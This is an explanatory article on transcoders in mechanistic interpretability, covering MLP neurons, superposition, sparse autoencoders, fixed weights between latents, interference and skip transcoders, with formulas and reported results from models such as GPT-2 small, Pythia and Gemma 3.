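# Transcoders as Replacements for MLP Neurons in Describing Language Models

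## MLP layers, neurons and the search for units that can be described

A transcoder is a layer that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer in a language model. It has many more units than the original but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers hope this will let a person, or another model, say in plain words what each unit does. Transcoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the computations inside trained neural networks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this work to reverse engineering compiled software.

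Neurons are the obvious units to describe because a network already has them. For several years most of the field considered them a poor choice, and transcoders came out of the search for better units. Researchers again disagree about whether that search was necessary.

### What an MLP layer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token position. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers are grouped into blocks of two. An attention layer moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called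 a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so an account of a model that omits these layers leaves out most of its parameters.

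A plain MLP layer takes its input $x$ from the residual stream, multiplies it by one matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry of that vector, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden vector is typically four times as long as the residual stream. Geva and colleagues wrote the same computation as a sum over the hidden entries:

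$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix and $v_i$ is a column of the second. Each term of the sum is one neuron. It compares the input with a fixed pattern $k_i$ to compute a single number $a_i$, its activation, then adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is also fixed. Only the activation changes from text to text. A full description of a neuron therefore covers both when $a_i$ is large and how adding $v_i$ affects the model's prediction.

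Because $\phi$ acts on each hidden entry separately, the entries are natural axes of the computation. The residual stream has no natural axes of this kind, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, on a grammar task, the sets of hidden activations that accounted for the model's choice of verb were about 100 times smaller than the corresponding sets of coordinates of the layer's output.

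Most recent open models have a gated version of the layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed under the name SwiGLU. It has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and Swish is roughly a smoothed ReLU. With equal parameter counts, Shazeer's test model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 with SwiGLU layers and 1.677 with plain ReLU layers. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and describes the theoretical reasons for its success as still poorly understood.

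The definition of a neuron carries over to gated layers. A neuron still scales one fixed output vector, but its activation is now a product of two factors, $a_i(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are rows of the gate and up matrices. Because the second factor can be negative, the neuron can subtract its vector as well as add it, and it may do so on different kinds of text. The activation is also rarely exactly zero, unlike that of a ReLU neuron that stays off, so counting the "active" neurons of a gated layer requires choosing a threshold.

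### Why neurons looked hard to describe

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, small enough to study closely. One of its neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and the only way to describe it is to list them all. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described one in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and explained why such neurons make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

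Estimates of how bad the problem is depend heavily on method. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score units on a rubric without knowing which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. Geva and colleagues got a more encouraging result when graduate students examined 160 neurons of a 16-layer model. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The two studies used different models and also showed annotators different evidence. Geva and colleagues showed only the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most strongly. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to respond to one thing when strongly activated but to a mix of things at lower activations. Even in Geva and colleagues' results, neurons averaged several patterns rather than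 one, though some of the patterns may be related.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a model needs to represent more features (properties of the text, such as "this is Arabic script") than it has neurons. Training therefore gives each feature a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause errors when two features are present together. Most features are absent from most text, so these errors are rare enough that representing the extra features is worthwhile. A single neuron then responds to every feature whose direction gives it substantial weight. One neuron in the 512-neuron model fits this hypothesis well. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages,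 whose directions can overlap with few errors because text is rarely in two of them at once.

Superposition is only a conjectured cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues worked through another case. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and the text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that token right and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69.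 Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

The hypothesis faced a stronger challenge in October 2026, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the example that had introduced it. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had shown a car feature apparently spread over a set of dog neurons in the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so the network was not storing a car there. A retraining experiment provides further evidence against the hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after changes to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted along with the shortage.

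That is good evidence about one image model. Cammarata offers the wider claim as a working hypothesis, and it is still debated for language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in one large model have a single dominant role, while inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons on each token.

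### What a sparse autoencoder describes

If features are directions, the natural response to superposition is to look for the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on vectors recorded from inside the model. In the version Bricken and colleagues used, it turns a vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f_i$ and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

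$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $i$ is one latent, the SAE's counterpart of a neuron. Its encoder vector $e_i$ determines when it is active, and its decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it contributes; $b$ and $c_i$ are learned offsets. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

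The training loss has two terms, the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the activations, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Researchers want to minimize the number of active latents, but that count has no useful gradient, so they train with the L1 penalty instead. After training, they report the count as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. L0 usually refers to one layer, so in a model with 30 layers, an L0 of 50 per layer means an average of 1,500 active latents per token.

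Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate this latent, and switching the latent off makes the model worse at predicting Arabic. The latent's direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with it is the one that responds to a mix of non-English languages, so a search through the neurons would have missed the Arabic latent. On the rubric where the median neuron scored 0, the median latent scored 12.

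However, an SAE reconstructs its own input, so it describes which directions are present at one point in the model but not how the MLP layer turned its input into its output. Putting one SAE before the layer and another after it does not solve this, because the path from an earlier latent to a later one still runs through the original neurons, often a great many of them, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that feeds a latent after the MLP layer. A researcher can measure how much the first contributed to the second on a particular sentence, but the strength of that link depends on which neurons the sentence activated. The measurement therefore does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether another sentence with a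 Polish surname would fail to activate it. Averaging over many sentences gives a general tendency but no longer explains any particular sentence.

### Three demands that pull against each other

A better unit would avoid the failings of both neurons and SAE latents. Few units should be active on any one token, or the explanation of a single prediction becomes too long to read. Together, the units should reproduce the layer's input-output function on any text. A reader should be able to predict when a unit will be active from a one-sentence description of it.

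Neurons capture an MLP layer's input-output function exactly, since they make up the layer. But they do badly on sparsity, at least in the model that Geva and colleagues examined, where a typical piece of text activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. SAE latents are much sparser and easier to describe, but they don't model the layer's input-output function.

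Getting all three at once is hard because improving one tends to worsen another. The most direct conflict is between sparsity and faithfulness, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off. Raising it leaves fewer latents active, but the sum of their vectors is then further from the vector it should match. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the output of their 4,096-latent SAE, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Even perfect descriptions of those latents could not explain the remaining 21 percent.

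A larger dictionary recovers some of what was lost. With 131,072 latents and the same penalty, the figure was 94.5 percent. But that gain of about 15 percentage points requires describing 32 times as many units, and Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to take more latents than the last. As the dictionary grows, broad latents also break up into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Describing one of them as firing on "the" no longer identifies it, so the description must also specify the context precisely enough to distinguish that latent from its neighbours.

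Easy descriptions are also not very useful by themselves. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model after randomly shuffling its weights, which removed what the model had learned. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". These latents are easy to describe, but the descriptions only reflect the text and don't explain a trained model's computation.

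A transcoder keeps the SAE's two-part objective, but it reads the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. Training therefore optimises partly for faithfulness to the layer's function, though the penalty that keeps few latents active still works against it.

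## How a per-layer transcoder stands in for an MLP layer

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Its input $x$ is the vector that the layer receives, which is the residual stream after a normalisation step that rescales it. Its output should match the vector that the layer adds back to the residual stream. Between the two it has the same parts as an SAE:

$$z_i(x) = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$$

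As before, $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$, and $c_i$ is its bias. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the activations $z_i$ to zero on any given token.

This is the formula for a plain MLP layer with $e_i$ in place of $k_i$ and $d_i$ in place of $v_i$. With ReLU as $\sigma$, a transcoder is an MLP layer that is wider than the original and has far fewer units active at once. A transcoder can have this form even when it imitates a gated layer, whose neurons multiply two factors together, because training only compares outputs.

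To train one, researchers run the original model over a large amount of text and record what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out. They then adjust the transcoder to minimise

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

and leave the original model as it was. Even a small layer takes a lot of data. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, used about 1.6 billion recorded vectors to train 4,096 latents on a layer of 1,024 neurons.

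### Three ways to keep most latents off

The L1 penalty in the ReLU version above is known to shrink the activations of latents that should be active. Suppose one latent, with a decoder vector of length 1, should have activation $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ over $z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too small by a constant amount.

TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly. However, a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. Whether a latent is on also depends on the values of the other latents, so the same value of $e_i \cdot x + c_i$ can be among the $k$ largest in one sentence but not in another.

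JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Because the output jumps at the threshold, ordinary gradients give no information about where to set it, so training uses a smoothed substitute near the jump. Turner and colleagues used JumpReLU with an L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Without that factor, training could halve the penalty without changing the output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

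### What changes from an SAE

The formulas for a transcoder are nearly the same as those for an SAE. In the software library of OpenMOSS, an open-source interpretability project, the two share one configuration class, and the user only sets different points in the model for input and output.

| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a vector $x$ from one point in the model | the MLP layer's input $x$ |
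| Encoder | dot product, bias, sparse activation | the same |
| Decoder | sum of scaled decoder vectors | the same |
| Target | $x$ itself | $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ |
| Error term | $\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \rVert^2$ | $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2$ |
| Sparsity term | $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$ | $\lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$ |

The new target makes the task harder. An SAE trained on the MLP layer's output receives that output and only needs to split it into parts. A transcoder receives only the layer's input and has to compute the output from it, with just one dot product and one threshold per latent. In models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues still found their transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity and faithfulness, although the harder task could have required more active latents or caused larger errors.

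The idea is older than that test. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks and Mueller (2023) released code for "MLP stretchers", following a suggestion by Max Li. They reasoned that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so one could train a wider layer to do the same job as the MLP layer and look at its units. The results "seemed decent", but they didn't pursue them. Templeton, Batson and colleagues described three versions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024). The first predicted the values after the MLP layer's nonlinearity from the values before it, the second predicted the layer's whole output from the residual stream, and the third did the same for an attention layer. Researchers now call the second a transcoder. Both MLP versions gave interpretable latents, though the team could not yet say whether these were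 better or worse than SAE latents. They were more confident that transcoders make it much easier to trace how one latent affects another.

### A fixed weight between two latents

A small example shows where the advantage comes from. Take a residual stream with only two dimensions and a transcoder with three latents:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Bias | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (2, 0) |
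| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1.5 | (0, −1) |

On input (1, 0), the three dot products plus biases are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only latent 1 fires, at 0.5. It adds 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) to the residual stream.

Suppose a latent in a later layer has encoder vector (0.5, 1). It takes the dot product of that vector with the residual stream, so from latent 1 it receives (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5. We can also calculate this from the dot product of latent 1's decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, which is (2, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 1. Multiplying this weight by latent 1's activation, 0.5, again gives 0.5.

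The second way is more useful because the weight of 1 doesn't depend on the input. Whenever latent 1 fires, it contributes exactly its activation to the later latent. The weights from latents 2 and 3 are 0 and −1. On input (1, 1), all three latents fire at 0.5, and the later latent receives 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. On input (0, 1), only latent 2 fires, and the later latent receives 0. So for inputs made of zeros and ones, this transcoder passes on a signal when the first property is present and the second is absent. We can work this out from the three weights and the conditions under which each latent fires, without running the model on every input.

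In general, the contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ with encoder vector $e'_j$ is

$$e'_j \cdot \big(z_i(x)\,d_i\big) = \underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e'_j)}_{\text{fixed weight}}$$

The same calculation also works for the model's input and output. Replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding shows which tokens activate an early latent. Replacing $e'_j$ with the vector that the model uses to score an output token shows which next tokens a latent makes more likely.

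In a real transformer, the later latent also receives contributions from everything else in the residual stream, including attention layers, and fires only if the total is high enough. The normalisation step before each layer divides by a number that varies with the input, and the amount of information that attention moves between positions varies too. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computed links of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their links are exact for the transcoders only when the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held at their values on a particular text. The links therefore leave out how a latent might change where the model attends.

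### Why SAE latents have no such weight

Now put one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it. Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of a latent in the first and $e'_j$ the encoder vector of a latent in the second. A small increase in the first latent's activation changes the input of the second latent by

$$\sum_n (e'_j \cdot v_n)\;\phi'(k_n \cdot x + b_n)\;(k_n \cdot d_i)$$

where the sum runs over the layer's neurons. The outer factors are fixed. The middle one is the slope of the nonlinearity, which depends on the input. For a ReLU neuron it is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

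Even with only two neurons, the effect of one SAE latent on another can depend on the text. Suppose the fixed factors multiply to +1 for neuron A and −1 for neuron B. The first latent then promotes the second on texts where only A is on, suppresses it where only B is on, and has no effect where both are on. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, has 3,072 neurons.

A transcoder moves the MLP layer's nonlinearity inside the latents, where each one has a single threshold, and leaves only additions and dot products between one latent and the next. This holds only to the extent that the transcoder is accurate, because the original neurons still produce whatever part of the layer's output the transcoder misses.

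### Tracing circuits in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed weights to trace circuits, which are small sets of connected units that account for a particular behaviour. They started from one latent on one text and multiplied activations by the fixed weights to find the earlier latents that contributed most to it. They then repeated this for each of those latents.

To test whether such circuits explain anything, they ran blind case studies. They picked a latent and tried to work out what it responds to from its connections, without looking at the text that activates it. This guards against a common weakness of interpretability work, where a researcher guesses a pattern from a few examples and then finds connections that fit.

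One of these studies concerned a latent in layer 8. In the first text the researchers examined, layer-0 latents for semicolons contributed to its activation from the current token, while latents for years such as 1973 and for an opening parenthesis contributed from earlier tokens. A layer-6 latent that they had no description for also contributed. Its strongest fixed weights came from two layer-0 latents, one for Polish surnames and one for English surnames, so they took it to be a surname latent. From these contributions they guessed that the layer-8 latent fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and its strongest examples confirmed the guess. Weaker examples also included semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, which they had not predicted.

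The method did not always work. In another blind study, the researchers failed to work out that a latent fires on economic statistics before they looked at its strongest examples. They had also built the method, so other people might do worse with it. Still, a correct guess as specific as citation semicolons is unlikely to be luck.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed in terms of neurons. Given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1737 to a year beginning with "17", GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to endings greater than 37. Earlier work had found that MLP layer 10 is important for this. In the transcoder for that layer, they found individual latents that respond to particular ranges of starting years and raise the scores of later years. When they kept only a small number of units in the layer, transcoder latents preserved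 the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. This advantage must eventually disappear as the number grows, because all 3,072 neurons together reproduce the layer exactly and a transcoder does not.

Neither result shows that changing a latent affects the model's behavior as its connections suggest. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in the Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model has latents for the coming word, and these feed other latents that promote "a" or "an". Setting the latents for the coming word to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five on examples the model got wrong made it much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen latents did not help. When they froze all the other latents,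 so that only the direct links to the output could act, the effects were much weaker, which fits a circuit with an intermediate step. But the same interventions had almost no effect on sentences where the more common "a" was correct.

### Strong weights that do no work

All of these circuits start from a particular text. A more ambitious use of the fixed weights would be to read them directly, like a program, and learn what the model does on any text, but interference gets in the way.

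A transcoder has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Nearly every pair of latents therefore has some fixed weight between them, even if that weight plays no useful role in the model. Suppose that in the example above a fourth latent, for Korean text, has decoder vector (0, 3). Its weight to the later latent is 3, three times that of latent 1. If other latents that fire on Korean text always lower the later latent's input by more than this one raises it, the later latent stays off, and the largest weight in the table never has a visible effect.

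In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many weights connecting pairs of latents that were never active together across millions of tokens. This originally led them to draw a separate graph for each prompt, as in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*. Inactive latents send no signal, so most irrelevant links drop out of a prompt's graph. The researchers also tried to make the general weights usable by scaling each one according to how often the two latents it connects are active together. But at that point they had no direct evidence that the links they discarded were interference.

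Turner and colleagues got that evidence from a model with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They left out normalisation so that the paths through the model would be fixed products of matrices. The model was small enough that, after replacing its MLP neurons with transcoder latents, they could calculate the weight of every link among tokens, positions, latents and output tokens, about 331 million weights in all. A one-layer model has no links from one transcoder latent to another, so they measured the same kind of weight as in the example above, but not that particular link.

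A weight's effectiveness measures how much the model's predictions change without it. Its helpfulness measures how much worse the predictions get on average without it, so a negative value means the predictions are better on average without the weight.

The clearest case of interference involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths outweigh it so heavily that it has little effect. A badly trained transcoder can't be the cause, because the direct path doesn't pass through the transcoder. The example also shows a limit of per-prompt graphs, which would include this useless link because "IN" is present in the prompt and makes the link active.

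A latent's largest weights only sometimes match the text it fires on. One latent fires on Chinese text, and its largest weights go to tokens that make up Chinese characters. Another fires at the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights go to Arabic script. A third fires on newlines in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancels them, so they misleadingly suggest that the latent responds to where a token is. The latent gets its signal from attention to earlier code, and strong negative weights from whitespace tokens keep it off everywhere except at newlines.

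Across the whole model, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it matters, and its effectiveness was a better one. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in every group of weights the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total help was about 13 times the total harm. So interference makes the weights hard to read much more than it damages the model's predictions.

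Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, all the weights together improve on random guessing by about 4.9 nats. These figures describe the weights alone, because the team added the transcoder's own error back in throughout. Many of the connections that appear in the fixed weights therefore have little effect on the loss. But measuring effectiveness takes a pass over a large body of text (about 537 million tokens here), so the remaining weights are no longer independent of the inputs the researchers used.

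Keeping 15 percent of the weights still leaves about 50 million, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1 percent were kept, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, predictions were much worse. Ranking the weights by helpfulness might work better. The team estimates that 2.4 percent of the weights, or about 8 million for a one-layer model, would carry 90 percent of the total help, but this does not account for the effect of removing many weights at once. Turner and colleagues doubt that any other way of ranking the weights would do much better, and suspect that the units are the problem. Several of their transcoder's latents are still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too.

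## Skip transcoders and the linear part of an MLP layer

The fixed weights between latents describe an MLP layer only as far as the transcoder reproduces it. A sparse transcoder may not reproduce it very well, because with only a few latents active, its output responds to changes in only a few directions of the input, while the original layer may respond to changes in all of them. To address this, a skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output. The path improves reconstruction, but it is a large matrix with no description.

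### The rank argument

Take a transcoder with 32 latents active on some token. If the input changes by a vector $\delta$, small enough that no latent switches on or off, the output changes by

$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} (e_i \cdot \delta)\,d_i$$

Each term responds to one input direction and changes the output along one direction. The output can therefore change only within the space spanned by the 32 active decoder vectors, and a small input change orthogonal to all 32 encoder vectors has no effect. The Jacobian, the matrix that maps small input changes to output changes, has rank at most 32, meaning that it can change the output in at most 32 independent directions.

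Pythia 160M is a small open model with a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron adds a rank-one term to the layer's Jacobian, weighted by the slope of the nonlinearity. Pythia's nonlinearity is smooth, so almost every neuron has a nonzero slope on every token, and the Jacobian's rank can be as high as 768. On any one token, small changes to the input along at least 736 of the 768 directions have no effect on the transcoder's output.

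For example, suppose an MLP layer only subtracts half of its input, so that its output is $-x/2$. This function is simple to describe, but its Jacobian has rank 768, so an exact copy needs at least 768 active latents on every token. A transcoder limited to 32 active latents would use all of them and still approximate the layer poorly.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose raised the rank problem in January 2025 as the reason for adding a skip path. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) described the same limit in terms of the output, which must lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. They called this a potential limit. It applies to one token at a time, and since different tokens activate different latents, a wide transcoder can still respond to every direction across different texts. Even a single latent could produce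 exactly the right output on a single token, but a low-rank map can't match how the layer's output changes as the input varies around that token.

A high rank also doesn't show that all 768 directions matter. Any matrix splits into independent pieces with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, known as singular values, and the best approximation of rank $k$ keeps the $k$ strongest. The cosine similarity between the matrix and that approximation (1 means a perfect match) is

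$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

With 768 singular values and $k = 32$, this comes to 0.20 if they are all equal and 0.75 if $\sigma_i$ falls off as $1/\sqrt{i}$. How much the rank limit hurts therefore depends on how quickly the layer's singular values fall off.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) calculated this ceiling for layers of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and compared it with six trained transcoders. At layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was only about 0.3. In late layers generally, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below an equal number of the model's own most active neurons, and those neurons got most of the way to the ceiling. These results suggest that the ceiling is well below 1, so the rank limit is real in these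 models, and that rank isn't the transcoders' only problem, since they didn't reach the ceiling. The calculation counted only the latents, so it doesn't measure how much a skip path would help.

### Adding a linear path

A skip transcoder adds one term to the transcoder's formula:

$$\mathrm{ST}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i + Sx$$

$S$ is a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. It has no threshold and acts on every token. The Jacobian is now $S$ plus the terms from the active latents, so it can have any rank. For the invented layer that subtracts half of its input, $S$ can compute the whole output without any active latents.

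Part of an MLP layer's computation may be roughly linear, even though the layer as a whole is not. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) hoped that the skip path would model this part, so that the latents would only need to model what is new or nonlinear in the layer. They had in mind, for example, a feature already in the residual stream that the layer only rotates or rescales. They credit the idea to Dunefsky and colleagues, while other papers credit Paulo and colleagues.

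An SAE's decoder usually starts as a copy of its encoder. Because a transcoder isn't trained to reconstruct its input, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, start its decoder vectors at zero instead. They also start $S$ at zero and the offset $b$ at an average of the layer's outputs, so before training the skip transcoder produces the same output for every token. The encoder vectors don't change on the first training step, because they affect the output only through decoder vectors that are still zero.

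The skip path also makes it easy to turn a trained skip transcoder into a model of the residual stream. The MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so adding the identity matrix to $S$ gives

$$x + \mathrm{ST}(x) \approx x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

which is the stream after the layer has acted. (In a model that normalises the layer's input, the added $x$ has to be the vector from before normalisation.) No retraining is necessary, and the error is exactly the same vector as before. It will usually look smaller as a percentage, though, because the residual stream contains much more than one layer's output. Error percentages for residual-stream models and for single-layer transcoders are therefore not comparable.

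### How much reconstruction improves

Paulo and colleagues measured how much an SAE, a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder, each with 32 active latents, raised the prediction loss of Pythia 160M. The plain transcoder's increase was about 12 percent larger than the SAE's. The skip transcoder's was about a third smaller than the SAE's and about 40 percent smaller than the plain transcoder's. With 64 active latents, the plain transcoder again did worse than the SAE.

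Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least on par with SAEs, so the plain transcoder's result is disappointing. The rank argument can't explain it, because an SAE with 32 active latents also has a Jacobian of rank at most 32, and its target, the identity, has full rank. A likelier reason is that the transcoder's task is harder.

The comparison between the SAE and the skip transcoder is also a little unequal. An SAE can't usefully have a skip path, because the identity matrix would reconstruct the input perfectly without the latents. Some of the skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE must therefore come from a dense component that the SAE can't have. Comparing the skip transcoder with the plain transcoder is a fairer test of the skip path.

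Paulo and colleagues also compared SAEs with skip transcoders on Pythia 410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Quirke and colleagues, two of whom worked on that earlier paper, write that it found plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip path fixes this.

The extra weights in a skip transcoder are unlikely to explain its advantage. GPT-2 small has the same 768 dimensions as Pythia 160M, and the transcoders that Oldfield and colleagues trained on it each have 24,576 latents and 37.7 million weights. Adding a skip path to one of these would add about 590,000 weights, or 1.6 percent. The same number of weights would be enough for only 384 more latents.

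The largest set of skip transcoders is in Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each transcoder comes in versions with and without the skip path. McDougall and colleagues measured the fraction of variance unexplained, the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average output. At a given L0, the versions with a skip path left less variance unexplained.

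They also traced which latents contributed to the prediction of the next token after "The National Data Authority (N". With the skip path, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence. This result comes from one prompt on the 1-billion-parameter model. The count also favours skip transcoders because it includes only latents, so anything the matrix $S$ carries from one latent to another does not add to it.

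Two other results make the skip path look less impressive. In the first, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP layer with its own most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction, and then added a skip path. The path reduced the unexplained variance but did not bring the model's predictions any closer to the original's. This finding may not carry over to transcoders, because a replacement built from real neurons starts with exact pieces of the layer, and the Pythia 160M comparison did show a lower prediction loss with a skip path. Still, it is a reason not to judge a skip path by reconstruction error alone.

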